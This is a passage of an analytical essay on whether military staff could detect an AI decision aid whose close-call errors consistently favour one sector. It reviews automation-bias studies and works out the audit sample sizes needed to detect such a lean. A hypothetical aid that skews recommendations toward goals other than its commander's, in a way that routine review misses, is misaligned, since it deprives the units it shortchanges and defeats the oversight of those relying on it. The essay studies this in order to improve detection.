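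Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference does not show how much more checking would have been enough to find it. Knowledge of the subject helped, with self-described beginners resolving about 17 percent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The military equivalent of an advanced programmer would be an officer who knows ammunition supply well, rather than one who has used Maven for a long time.

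One comparison bears on whether an obvious mistake would put a staff on guard. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was narrowly significant in a statistical test that allowed for repeated measurements of the same people, and only six participants contributed to the lower figure.

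The result suggests that alertness after a visible failure fades very quickly, but fading alone would not explain a detection rate this low. Participants who had not yet met a visible failure in the round caught about 39 percent of silent defects. If alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to around that level rather than dropping to 9 percent. Some of the gap may be due to chance or to differences between tasks that the analysis did not fully remove. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from 8 to 75 percent.

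The agent in this experiment was also not usually right, as its initial code was defective in four of the six tasks. Only two of those defects were visible. Participants therefore missed silent defects without first seeing the long run of good work that produces complacency in the aviation studies. The passing check probably misled them, because they accepted it as evidence about requirements it did not cover.

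People respond to errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 participants a generative AI system that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of diagram-drawing tasks. Participants who observed more errors used it less. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, which surprised the researchers.

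If officers behaved the same way, they would not excuse an aid's mistakes just because the decisions were difficult. That is mildly encouraging for the North-and-South case, where every mistake occurs in a difficult decision. But the officers would first have to notice the mistakes, and they might then use the aid less for everything, including the clear cases it gets right.

### From plain failures to subtle ones

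None of these researchers studied a skewed aid, but readers could easily draw a pessimistic conclusion about one from their work. People overlook plain failures of highly reliable systems. A skewed aid is also highly reliable, and its failures are less plain because the option it recommends in a close call looks reasonable. Readers could therefore conclude that officers will surely miss these failures, and so miss the skew.

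The conclusion seems stronger than the evidence because it extends a result from an easier case to a harder one. This inference is valid only if the two cases are otherwise alike or if their other differences make detection harder for the officer, and only some of those differences do.

In the 1993 experiment, people overlooked plain failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but not when they could give the monitoring their full attention. An officer whose only job was to examine the aid's recommendations might therefore do much better than a busy pilot. Few headquarters are likely to provide such an officer, though, since one attraction of the software is that it saves staff.

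Full attention may not be enough to catch automation errors when the output is hard to check. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, contrary to the usual view among human factors specialists. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automation's output was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that automation bias depends on how much mental effort a decision demands, and that multitasking is only one source of that effort.

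Studies have reported automation bias in widely differing ways, and few have reported whether it was statistically significant against a control group. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with software that advises on prescriptions, neither interruptions nor task complexity changed how often participants made errors attributable to automation bias. According to the paper, participants had plenty of time to resume the task after an interruption and could see their partly completed orders on the screen, so heavier competing work might have had an effect.

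The decision about ammunition is more like the diagnostic tasks than the gauge. To check one recommendation, an officer has to compare stocks, expected fighting and road conditions, perhaps using outdated reports. Giving the officer no other tasks would help, but we cannot assume that detection would be as efficient as Parasuraman and colleagues observed in 1993.

### How reliable the aid appears

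The skewed aid's 90 percent accuracy is probably not high reliability by the standards of Bailey and Scerbo's "realistic" systems, and it falls between the two better displays that Foroughi and colleagues used. Officers who saw every mistake would see about one in every ten recommendations, which should be enough to keep them checking.

However, they would not see every mistake. In a simulator, the gauge shows the malfunction whether or not the automated routine reports it, but after a truck has gone North, usually nothing on the screen shows that South needed it more. If no one learns the outcome of the close calls, the officers can judge the aid only on the eighty clear cases, all of which it gets right. The reliability they perceive, which governs how much they check, could therefore be close to 100 percent.

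This supports the pessimistic view and also changes what counts as complacency. Officers who have never seen the aid make a mistake are reasonable to check it only occasionally, given their evidence. If they lack information about outcomes, training them to be more conscientious would address the wrong problem.

*Looks Fine to Me* offers some support for giving people feedback on their results. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks and saw how their first solutions had performed before starting the second round. They resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. Practice may also have contributed, and there was no comparison group that went without feedback. A supply staff would have trouble copying this method, because the researchers knew which code was defective, while a headquarters has no list of correct answers for its close calls.

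Real aids also make ordinary mistakes, some of them obvious. If an aid recommended sending shells to a depot that closed last week, the staff would probably check its next few recommendations more carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that this effect may not last, and an officer could easily correct the address without questioning the choice between North and South.

### Judging a recommendation

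An officer monitoring recommendations has an advantage over one monitoring a gauge, because a recommendation gets at least a moment's attention. A gauge can go unread for an hour, but somebody has to accept or reject a draft supply order before it takes effect.

Some experiments on automation do reproduce this arrangement. In six of the studies that *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews, participants responded to proposals from an automated system. Some chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, using criteria such as speed and coverage. Others acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. These tasks are closer to command than watching dials is, but they give participants criteria for judging a proposal, and in the unmanned-vehicle studies those criteria identify a best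 plan. An officer comparing two sectors with almost equal needs may have the right criteria and still be unable to choose between them.

Staff may pay very little attention when they sign an order. Several of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described approving an agent's actions without examining them. An aid that requires a signature on every order can produce a complete record of human approval even if staff check hardly anything, which would make it hard for outsiders to measure how much they check.

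Rejecting a recommendation often takes more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. In a headquarters, approving a draft order may take one click, while changing its destination means finding another route and explaining the change to two sectors. An officer with a faint doubt about a close call therefore has good reason to approve the order.

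### One wrong output and a run of them

Participants monitoring the simulated aircraft looked for events, and the researchers could count a success each time someone responded to one. They could count responses to the silent defects in the programming study the same way, and each defect had its own cause and repair. Nobody asked participants whether the failures had anything in common, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the failures were biased in anyone's favour.

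Performance in these experiments therefore does not show whether an officer would notice a lean. Noticing one takes a memory or a record of several decisions, but an officer could suspect a lean without having caught a single wrong recommendation, for example because South keeps complaining.

The size of the effect is also hard to estimate. Researchers who plant one failure, as Bailey and Scerbo did, learn only whether each person caught it, while those who plant many get more precise figures from a system that fails unrealistically often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes this second criticism of two leading studies in which clinicians interpreted cases with an AI system's help. Because the error rates were deliberately high, the studies show that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias but not how large its effects would be in practice. Neither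 their results nor the 39 percent from the programming tasks can be used to estimate the size of the effect in a headquarters.

Officers who have other work to do and an aid that performs steadily will probably check a smaller share of its recommendations as the months pass, and an even smaller share when they are busy. Most of the evidence comes from aviation simulations without officers, but several experiments support the prediction, and the mechanism behind it makes sense outside a cockpit.

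Checking less often reduces the chance of catching several errors by a larger proportion than the chance of catching one. Suppose the staff examine 20 percent of recommendations at random, and examining a wrong one exposes the error half the time, which is generous for close calls. Each wrong recommendation has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Among the ten wrong recommendations in a hundred truckloads, the staff would expect to catch one, and the chance of catching three or more is about 7 percent. If they examine only 10 percent of recommendations, the expected number falls by half, but the chance of catching three or more falls to about 1 percent.

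A longer campaign makes up for some of this. Across a thousand truckloads, even the staff that examined 10 percent would catch about five wrong recommendations, all in North's favour. But different officers might catch them on different shifts, months apart, and none of the monitoring experiments estimates how likely anyone would be to connect them.

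## Random, systematic and directed errors

A staff that catches five wrong recommendations in a thousand can connect them only if the errors have something in common. Whether they do depends on the kind of error the aid makes, which the staff cannot infer from the aid's accuracy.

### What makes an error directed

A random error is a mistake whose occurrence and direction don't depend on whom it benefits. If typing slips occasionally sent a truck to the wrong sector, they would hurt South about as often as North. A systematic error recurs in the same direction or in the same circumstances, whatever its cause. A directed error is a systematic error that serves a goal other than the commander's.

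MCAS, the software Boeing built into the 737 MAX to make up for the aircraft's poor stability near a stall, made systematic errors that served nobody's interests. As van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, it pushed the nose down for eight and a half seconds whenever a sensor showed the wing at too steep an angle to the airflow, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted, and it repeated the push for as long as those conditions lasted. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights that crashed, the sensor reading was too high from take-off, although the aircraft was climbing normally, so MCAS made the same mistaken push each time the other two conditions were met.

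Unlike directed errors, which depend on who gains from them, errors caused by an outdated map depend on where the map is wrong. A different mistake in the map could have favoured South.

These definitions overlap in one place, since an error can be both systematic and random. For example, an aid might err only when the choice is close, but favour each sector equally often. Its errors are systematic because they recur in the same circumstances, and random because their direction does not depend on who benefits. A directed error cannot be random, because its direction depends on who benefits.

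### The same accuracy with a different outcome

Give each recommendation a number e. Let e be +1 if the aid sends North a truckload that South should have had, −1 if it makes the opposite mistake, and 0 if it is right. For n recommendations,

reliability = 1 − (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

net shift towards North = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Reliability measures how often an aid is wrong and ignores the direction of its errors. An aid that makes ten mistakes in a hundred recommendations is 90 percent reliable, regardless of which ten are wrong or which sector benefits.

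Now compare two such aids. One makes random errors, each as likely to favour North as South, and the other makes directed errors that all favour North. The directed errors move ten truckloads to North. The random errors average out to zero over many repetitions, but in any particular hundred recommendations they seldom cancel exactly. The expected size of the net shift, in one direction or the other, is

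10 × 252 / 2¹⁰ ≈ 2.5 truckloads

where 252 is the number of ways to split ten errors evenly between the two sectors. The ten errors balance exactly about a quarter of the time. They leave one sector six or more truckloads ahead about 11 percent of the time, and all ten favour North about once in a thousand.

The gap widens as the campaign goes on. After a thousand recommendations and a hundred errors, the random aid has caused an expected net shift of about eight truckloads, and the directed aid a shift of a hundred. As a share of all supplies, the random shift has fallen from 2.5 percent to 0.8 percent, while the directed shift is still 10 percent.

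Random errors do more harm than their net shift suggests. Both aids misdirect ten truckloads, and a load wrongly sent to South on Thursday does little to help if South ran out of shells on Tuesday. But a sector may cope with five missing loads and collapse without ten, so a one-sided shortage could be more dangerous than two moderate ones, depending on the battle.

Four hypothetical aids with the same accuracy show what the figure hides:

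| Aid | Where its ten errors fall | Reliability | Expected net shift | Whose end the errors serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | Anywhere | 90% | About 2.5 either way | Nobody's |
| Errs in close calls, without favour | Close calls | 90% | About 2.5 either way | Nobody's |
| Relies on reports that overstate South's stocks | Close calls | 90% | 10 to North | Nobody's |
| Skewed towards North | Close calls | 90% | 10 to North | Someone's or something's other than the commander's |

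The last two aids could issue identical orders for the whole hundred truckloads.

Human review widens the difference between the random aid and the skewed one. In the truckload example, eighty cases are clear and twenty are close. If the random aid's ten errors are spread evenly, eight fall in clear cases and two in close ones. Suppose an officer catches every error in a clear case and none in a close one. Review then raises the random aid's accuracy from 90 to 98 percent, and the two remaining errors leave an expected net shift of one truckload. The officer catches none of the skewed aid's errors, because all ten are in close cases. A commander who expects an officer in the loop to catch most of an aid's errors is therefore assuming that most of them fall in clear cases.

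### Whether a working aid can fail

To study how people cope with a machine's mistakes, an experimenter must first decide what counts as one. Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that human factors researchers have left this unclear, and that overly narrow or broad definitions limit what their models can explain. On the narrow definition, automation fails only when the automated system itself breaks down, while on the broad one, any misconception a person has about the automation counts as a failure.

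Skraaning and Jamieson reviewed three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition. According to Cooke's commentary, *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, the automation in these events worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part that had failed. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore distinguish elementary failures, which are isolated faults in a component, from systemic failures, which arise from the interplay among equipment, logic and functions. They put breakdowns between people and automation in another class and list human and organisational slips separately.

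If they are right, much of the evidence on monitoring comes from the kind of failure least like a skewed aid's. In the flight simulations, the malfunctions that an automated routine missed were isolated events, each with a definite moment when something went wrong. A skewed aid may have no broken part. Its software could pass every component test, and the model could process accurate stock reports exactly as its training shaped it to.

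A commentary in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, where the paper appeared, makes a related criticism of experiments that randomise failures without linking them to the context of the task. Randomising is useful because if an aid erred only on difficult cases, a researcher could not easily tell whether trust or difficulty led people to follow its bad advice. At West Point, chance decided whether a cadet's AI recommendation was right, so its correctness did not depend on the aircraft.

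Randomising makes these experiments good evidence about the effect of a single wrong recommendation, but it also keeps directed errors out of them. When chance decides which recommendations are wrong, the errors cannot favour anyone except by accident.

Several researchers accepted part of Skraaning and Jamieson's case and disputed the rest. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who studies situation awareness, objected that their taxonomy confuses causes with effects. Van Paassen and colleagues say it classifies visible symptoms, and they offer a complementary scheme based on mechanisms. They distinguish plain breakdowns, such as a dead sensor, from design-induced failures, in which the automation runs as programmed but still works against its users. In one of their examples, a device opened the cockpit door when a 737 MAX lost cabin pressure, as its designers intended, but the door slammed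 into a lavatory door and blocked it. They add failures of coordination between automation and people, such as a car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle before the driver can react, and failures in which several automated functions interfere with one another.

They judge success by whether the people responsible can still achieve their assigned goals. A skewed aid fails by that standard even when every part works, so it fits their scheme, probably as a design-induced failure. But they trace those failures to situations that the designers did not foresee. They also assume that designers set the automation's goals, and they leave reasoning about goals out of their model of automation because, in their 2024 judgment, no artificial intelligence was really aware of its goals or context. If training rewarded a model for something slightly different from what its developers meant, the designers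 could have foreseen every situation and still produced an aid that favours North.

In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) doubts that researchers need a classification to make progress, although she thinks one could help people who test operational systems. She asks who decides whether a system has met expectations, and whom an investigator should attribute the failure to when it has not. The phrase "automation failure" leads investigators to look at the technology, and "human performance challenges" leads them to look at the operators and their training. Neither phrase leads them to look at the organisation that bought the system or the agency that oversaw it. The first question is awkward to answer in the two-sector case, because the commander in North may find that the aid meets expectations very well.

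According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main job of human factors is to specify how an interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows. Such an interface would have helped with MCAS, because the pilots' instruments did not show the sensor reading that triggered it. It is harder to specify what an interface should show when an aid's advice leans one way, because the aid has no "favouring North" mode for a designer to display.

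These schemes sort failures by where they arise, or by the point at which people and machines lose track of each other, but not by whom they benefit. An experimenter who followed Skraaning and Jamieson's advice and injected systemic failures would come closer to the skewed aid, but the consequences could still fall evenly between North and South.

Experiments on linked failures are useful for understanding how officers might check an aid. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) describes a study of simulated air traffic control in which operators could have lower-degree automation, which organises information, and higher-degree automation, which recommends or takes a decision. The study concludes that having both could help operators when the higher-degree automation fails and the lower-degree automation stays reliable, but could harm them if both fail.

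An officer who doubts a recommendation for North may check it against the aid's own summary of stocks. That would catch a fault confined to the recommendation. If the same model wrote the summary and leaned the same way, the check would reassure the officer about a bad decision. This extends the result of the air traffic control study, which did not involve a lean, and it matters more as one model takes over more of the work. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing a course and specifying the action, all at once.

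The same commentary warns that researchers established the classic effects of automation only with trained operators in bounded domains. Wickens, in *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence*, sums up one of these effects as "The higher the tree, the harder it falls". The more of a task that automation takes over, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Officers are trained operators, but a war is not a bounded domain. The analogy also depends on the automation failing outright. A skewed aid never stops working, so an officer who has lost the skill of allocating ammunition by hand may never find out.

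### Constant faults, variable faults and trust

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) is the closest the older literature comes to comparing random and systematic errors. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant with a pump they could control by hand or leave on automatic. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer.

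Lee (2020) repeated the experiment in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. She recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba and analysed nine, because the other three let the milk tank run empty and crashed the plant. Depending on the session, the pump delivered exactly the rate the operators requested, always delivered 10 percent more, or varied randomly around the requested rate. The display could likewise be accurate, read 10 percent too high, or vary. A constant fault resembles a systematic error and a variable fault resembles a random one, but neither served anyone's goals.

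Lee expected variable faults to reduce trust more than constant ones, because operators can learn to recognise and anticipate a constant fault. Her results only partly support this. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one with variable errors, a statistically significant difference. Averaging her published figures for the constantly wrong display gives about 79. Faults in the pump itself, rather than its display, had no significant overall effect on trust.

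Operators scored 90.8 on average with the constant fault and 95.1 with the variable one. The constant fault therefore hurt production more, but it did not measurably reduce trust in the pump any further. This pattern would be worrying if it held for decision aids, because advice that consistently leans one way could then do more harm without losing more trust. But the constant fault was 10 percent, while the variable one usually stayed within about 2 percent of the request, so the constant fault's larger size may explain the lower output. With nine participants, the experiment could also have missed a real loss of trust.

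Lee failed to reproduce Muir and Moray's results on how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that operators' overall trust at first followed their faith in how the machine would cope with future situations, then their sense that they could depend on it, and finally their ability to predict it. In Lee's data, dependability was the best predictor throughout. Muir and Moray had also found that trust in the machine mostly meant belief in its competence, whereas Lee found that ratings of its "responsibility" predicted trust better in eight of the nine conditions. FORRT's public atlas of replications lists *Trust in automation. Part II* as a failed replication. That failure does not settle whether constant or variable faults reduce trust more, and nine students are too few to decide that question.

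Muir took the term "responsibility" from the sociologist Bernard Barber, for whom trusting people includes expecting them to put others' interests before their own when duty requires it. On the questionnaire, participants instead rated to what extent the pump performed the task it was designed to do and maintained the volume of milk in the system. This change is sensible, since a pump has no interests to put first. But a high score shows only confidence that the machine does its job, and doesn't measure beliefs about whose ends the job serves.

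Chiou identifies a similar gap in more recent work. John Lee and Katrina See's widely used definition treats trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Chiou writes that their way of measuring trust fits tasks that amount to signal detection, in which a person supervising a machine decides whether to rely on it. She and Lee hypothesize that in more open settings trust will depend more on whether values align. The older questionnaires would probably show that officers found a skewed aid competent and dependable, and the officers would be right about most of its recommendations.

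### Easy errors and hard errors

The skewed aid in the truckload example errs only in close calls, so it matters how people respond to mistakes on hard cases. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave participants an automated aid for detecting targets. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In another, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and its errors were either misses or false alarms.

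The aid's errors damaged trust most when they occurred on trials that people could easily do themselves. People who saw such errors disagreed with the aid more on difficult trials than people whose aid failed only on difficult trials, and so performed worse overall. Whether the errors were misses or false alarms made little difference.

If officers behave in the same way, the kind of error an aid makes could lead them to trust the one that is less accurate in close calls. Over a hundred truckloads, the random aid makes about eight bad recommendations in clear cases, such as sending shells to a sector with full magazines, while the skewed aid makes none. Staff using the random aid would tend to overrule it in the twenty close calls too, although it is right in about eighteen of them. Staff using the skewed aid would go along with it in close calls, where it is right in only ten of the twenty.

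If the first staff distrusted their random aid, ignored it in every close call and decided no better than chance, they would make about ten mistakes instead of two. That is as many as the skewed aid makes, although their mistakes would probably be spread across both sectors. An inspector comparing the two headquarters might well conclude that the second had the better aid and the more sensible officers.

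Anthis and colleagues found no such difference in their diagram-drawing experiment, which weakens the prediction. Perhaps people have become used to AI systems that fail at simple tasks and do very well at difficult ones. If so, an officer would infer less about an aid's hard decisions from its mistakes on easy ones, and the random aid would lose less trust than Madhavan and colleagues' results suggest.

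Even so, the skewed aid would keep an advantage, because people can penalise only the errors they know about, and mistakes in close calls may never be discovered. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, note that an aid's reliability can vary with context and that there is no clear account of how people track it. Officers might learn one reliability estimate for the whole aid or separate estimates for clear and close calls, but either way the estimates would leave out undiscovered mistakes.

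Madhavan and colleagues suggest telling operators specifically where their automation is weak. A warning that the aid is unreliable in close calls would be accurate for the skewed aid and might make officers use their own judgement in those cases. It would also be accurate for an aid that erred equally towards both sectors, so an officer who heeded it would still have no reason to suspect that the errors favoured North.

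### The experiment that nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have given officers, or anyone else doing a command task, a decision aid that experimenters had deliberately skewed. Armed forces might have run such a trial and classified it. The wrong advice in the published military studies came from chance, mislabelled images or a single exaggerated warning. None of these gives participants a series of errors that favour one party in close decisions.

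Of the experiments discussed here, one that Cooke describes has the setting closest to command and control. Demir and colleagues (2021) had three-member teams take reconnaissance photographs from a simulated ground station for a remotely piloted aircraft. One member was a confederate who pretended to be an autonomous system and failed in specific ways, such as misunderstanding what the others said. In other cases, the part of the display that showed location information failed.

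When the display failed, the two human members worked around it by passing each other the information they needed. When the supposed autonomous system failed, the only thing that worked was to keep repeating their request until it complied, and many teams gave up and flew on to the next target without a photograph. Some participants concluded that they must be at fault, because they were new to the task and expected an artificial intelligence to know more than they did.

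A staff might react the same way to a doubtful recommendation. A junior logistics officer who thinks South needs the truck and sees the aid choose North may conclude that the aid has noticed something in the data. Officers with years in the job should be less ready to defer than these novices, but people in Demir and colleagues' experiment blamed themselves even for obvious failures.

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe came closer to studying this kind of error. They gave participants a machine-learning aid for maintenance decisions and tested whether disclosing more of its reasoning helped them identify whether the factors it used, and the weight it gave each, matched stated best practice. An aid that gives one factor too much weight makes systematic errors, and if the extra weight happened to favour one depot, its orders would look like those of a skewed aid. The disclosures made no significant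 difference to participants' assessment of the situation, reliance on the aid, trust or workload.

This shows only that the extra information did not reliably help; participants may still have spotted bad weights. They also had a written standard to compare the aid against. A headquarters has doctrine on who should get ammunition first, but it rarely determines which of two sectors in similar trouble should have priority.

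A direct test would have to randomise which aid each officer uses instead of randomising individual errors. Researchers could compare three aids, all 90 percent reliable. The first would scatter its errors across every kind of case. The second would err only in close calls, favouring each sector equally, and the third would err only in close calls, always favouring North. Comparing the first two would isolate the effect of difficulty, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of direction, which no experiment described so far has measured.

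Such a test would also have to be much longer than existing ones. The West Point cadets judged ten aircraft in about twelve minutes. An aid that is 90% accurate would make about one mistake in ten judgments, too few for anyone to tell whether its errors favor one direction.

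## Seeing a lean in one decision and across many

An officer can tell that one recommendation is wrong by comparing it with the facts of the case. Detecting a lean requires comparing a whole series of recommendations with what an honest aid would have recommended. The military experiments on wrong advice tested how people handle single cases. An officer could be excellent at that and still miss a lean that a clerk with no knowledge of artillery might find by counting.

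### Plain errors and defensible ones

Suppose an aid makes ten plain errors, such as sending shells to a sector whose magazines are full, and an officer has a 30 percent chance of catching each one. If the catches are independent, even this fairly inattentive officer has about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of catching at least one and learning that the aid makes mistakes. The chance is lower if the officer misses the errors for a shared reason, such as never opening the magazine reports.

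Learning that the aid leans takes longer. The officer would expect to catch three of the ten errors. If all three favoured North, the officer could reasonably put that down to luck, since an aid that erred at random would produce the same result one time in eight. Five in a row for North would happen by chance about one time in thirty-two. An officer who catches 30% of errors needs about 17 errors to catch five, which means about 170 recommendations from an aid that is right nine times in ten.

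Each time the skewed aid in the truckload example sends a load North in a close call, an officer with the stock reports in hand could defend the choice. The chance of catching any one of these errors is close to zero, and it is still very small over ten decisions. The only remaining evidence of the lean is the record of how often the aid chose North when South had about as good a claim.

That aid would be easy to find from the record because it sends every close load North. An honest aid would send all twenty of twenty close loads North about once in a million times. An aid that favoured North in only 60 percent of close calls would be harder to find, but it could still move ammunition from one sector to the other. It would send about twelve of twenty close loads North, and an honest aid sends twelve or more North a quarter of the time.

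### How long the record has to be

Assume that an honest aid would choose North in 50 percent of close calls. The staff counts the close loads that went North and raises the alarm if the count is so high that an honest aid would reach it no more than 5 percent of the time. It also wants an 80 percent chance of raising the alarm if the aid really does lean. The number of close calls it needs is

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

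where p₀ is the honest share (0.5), p₁ is the skewed share, z₁ is 1.645 (for the 5 percent false-alarm rate) and z₂ is 0.842 (for the 80 percent chance of detection). The formula treats the count as normally distributed, the same approximation that NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, uses for tests of this kind. An exact calculation would ask for a few more cases.

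For a 60 percent lean, the expression in square brackets is 12.35, and its square is about 153. The staff would raise the alarm if about 87 or more of 153 close loads went North. On average, an honest aid would send 76 or 77 of them North, and the leaning aid would send 92.

| Share of close calls the aid gives North | Possible directions tested | Close calls needed | Recommendations, if one in ten is close | Extra loads sent North by then |
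|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 153 | about 1,500 | 15 |
| 55% | 1 | 616 | about 6,200 | 31 |
| 60% | 20 | 330 | 3,300 | 33 |

A headquarters that allocated fifty truckloads a day would need a month to detect the 60 percent lean and about four months to detect the 55 percent one, because halving the lean quadruples the time needed to find it. The smaller lean deprives South of half as much ammunition per decision, so by the time the staff has a good chance of seeing it, South has lost twice as much in total as it would have under the larger lean.

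The bottom row covers a staff that doesn't know which lean to look for. The aid might favour South, or armoured units over infantry, or whichever commander fires the most. A staff that tested twenty independent possibilities at the 5 percent level would find at least one lean 64 percent of the time in an aid that had none. The usual correction divides the 5 percent by twenty, which raises z₁ to 2.807 and the number of close calls needed to about 330.

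Even 330 close calls would be enough only if each one bore on all twenty possibilities. Five sectors form ten pairs, and a lean could favor either sector in a pair, which also makes twenty directions. But a close call between two sectors is evidence only about that pair. If close calls were spread evenly across the pairs, the staff would need 3,300 of them, which would take 33,000 recommendations, or nearly two years at fifty truckloads a day.

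Some headquarters would accumulate cases much faster during an intense campaign. At the pace of the American strikes on Iran, a staff would see 1,500 recommendations in under five days, although choosing a target differs from choosing between two sectors.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The staff has to know which calls were close, because the 60 percent lean almost disappears if the staff counts every recommendation. Nine in ten cases are clear, and North gets half of those and 60 percent of the close ones, or 51 percent overall. Distinguishing 51 percent from 50 would take about 15,500 recommendations instead of 1,500. The aid could report its confidence in each case, but then the staff would be relying on it to identify which of the aid's recommendations to audit.

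The staff also has to know the honest share, and in practice nobody will hand it a figure of 50 percent.

A commander often makes one sector the main effort and wants close calls decided in its favor. If that sector is North, an aid that gave it 60 percent of close calls might be following the plan correctly, and an aid that gave it only half might be leaning away from it. Collecting more cases would make the 60 percent estimate more precise but wouldn't show what the figure should have been.

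The formula treats each close call as separate evidence, but the five close calls in a day may all depend on the same morning's stock report. If choices made on the same day have a correlation of 0.25, the number of close calls required rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 2, from 153 to 306. The aid must also stay the same throughout. When a contractor swaps the model, as happened with Maven in 2026, the count should start again from zero. The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies only to a single check of the record. A staff that checks every week and reacts the first time the count crosses the line will wrongly flag aids that have no lean more often than that.

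### What war takes away

The staff could drop some of these assumptions if it learned afterwards which close calls the aid had got wrong, though a headquarters seldom does. With that information, the staff could examine the errors directly instead of guessing how often North should have received the load.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when experience teaches good judgement. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating flawed intuitions, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions work, yet they agreed that the environment must offer reliable cues and that people must have an adequate opportunity to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test turns positive, because the signs are real and the nurses have seen many infants. Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition,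 and highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

Allocating ammunition seems to fall between these cases. Klein's account of how fire commanders decide, by recognising a familiar pattern and mentally testing the first plausible option, has also held up in studies of military command and control. An experienced logistics officer probably does recognise a sector that is about to run dry. But Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually expert at some of their tasks and not others. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with "hard" data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. An officer could likewise be good at spotting a false stock figure but poor at spotting a lean, having had years of practice only with stock figures.

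Outcomes in war are also hard to learn from because they arrive late and are ambiguous. A load misdirected on Tuesday may not matter until an attack the following week, when other officers are on shift. If North holds with the extra shells, nobody can tell whether it would have held without them.

The decision can also change the outcome that would have tested it. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls such environments "wicked." An early twentieth-century physician had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid, and he tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so the ones he suspected fell ill and his hunches came true.

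A supply system could produce the same loop. If North gets more shells, it fires more, its reported consumption rises, and the aid then forecasts a greater need there. After a few weeks the close calls may no longer look close, and the data will support sending loads North. This would also make the count unreliable, because the lean would now affect cases that the staff classes as clear.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) supports the emphasis on feedback with four experiments. Participants adjusted their reliance on an adviser to its quality only when they received explicit feedback about the right answers. Without it, they found an adviser that was always wrong just as convincing as one that was always right. In interactive conversations, an adviser was more persuasive when arguing for a true claim, but only if the participant was already confident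 of the true answer. An officer facing a close call is by definition not confident. If people without feedback can't tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are very unlikely to tell a 60 percent lean from an even split.

### A lean that participants got backwards

One experiment contains a small lean that its designers were not studying. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* ("data-generating process"), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people use advice when they don't know how it was produced. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. For each photograph, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate.

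The AI was right about 76 percent of the time, but it judged too many people to be over 21. Half of the 160 people photographed were over 21. The published rates imply that the AI put 90 in that group, wrongly including 24 who were younger and leaving out 14 who belonged there. Its "under 21" verdicts were therefore more reliable, correct 80 percent of the time against 73 percent for "over 21".

Participants believed the opposite. On average, those who received no information about the AI thought it was right 65 percent of the time when it chose "over 21" and 58 percent when it chose "under 21". The half who received the AI's accuracy figures also trusted "over 21" more (71 versus 62 percent). The accuracy figures may have misled them, because they gave the AI's success rate for people who really were over or under 21, not how often each verdict was right. Kovach and colleagues found no sign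 that participants changed how they used the advice over the 160 rounds.

A statistician might not have done much better with so short a record, because an unbiased AI would say "over 21" at least 90 times in 160 about 7 percent of the time, just above the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The experiment didn't test whether people can spot a lean, since nobody asked participants to look for one and they never learned what share of the people they judged were over 21. Still, it suggests that repeated exposure alone teaches people little about the direction of an adviser's errors and may mislead them about it.

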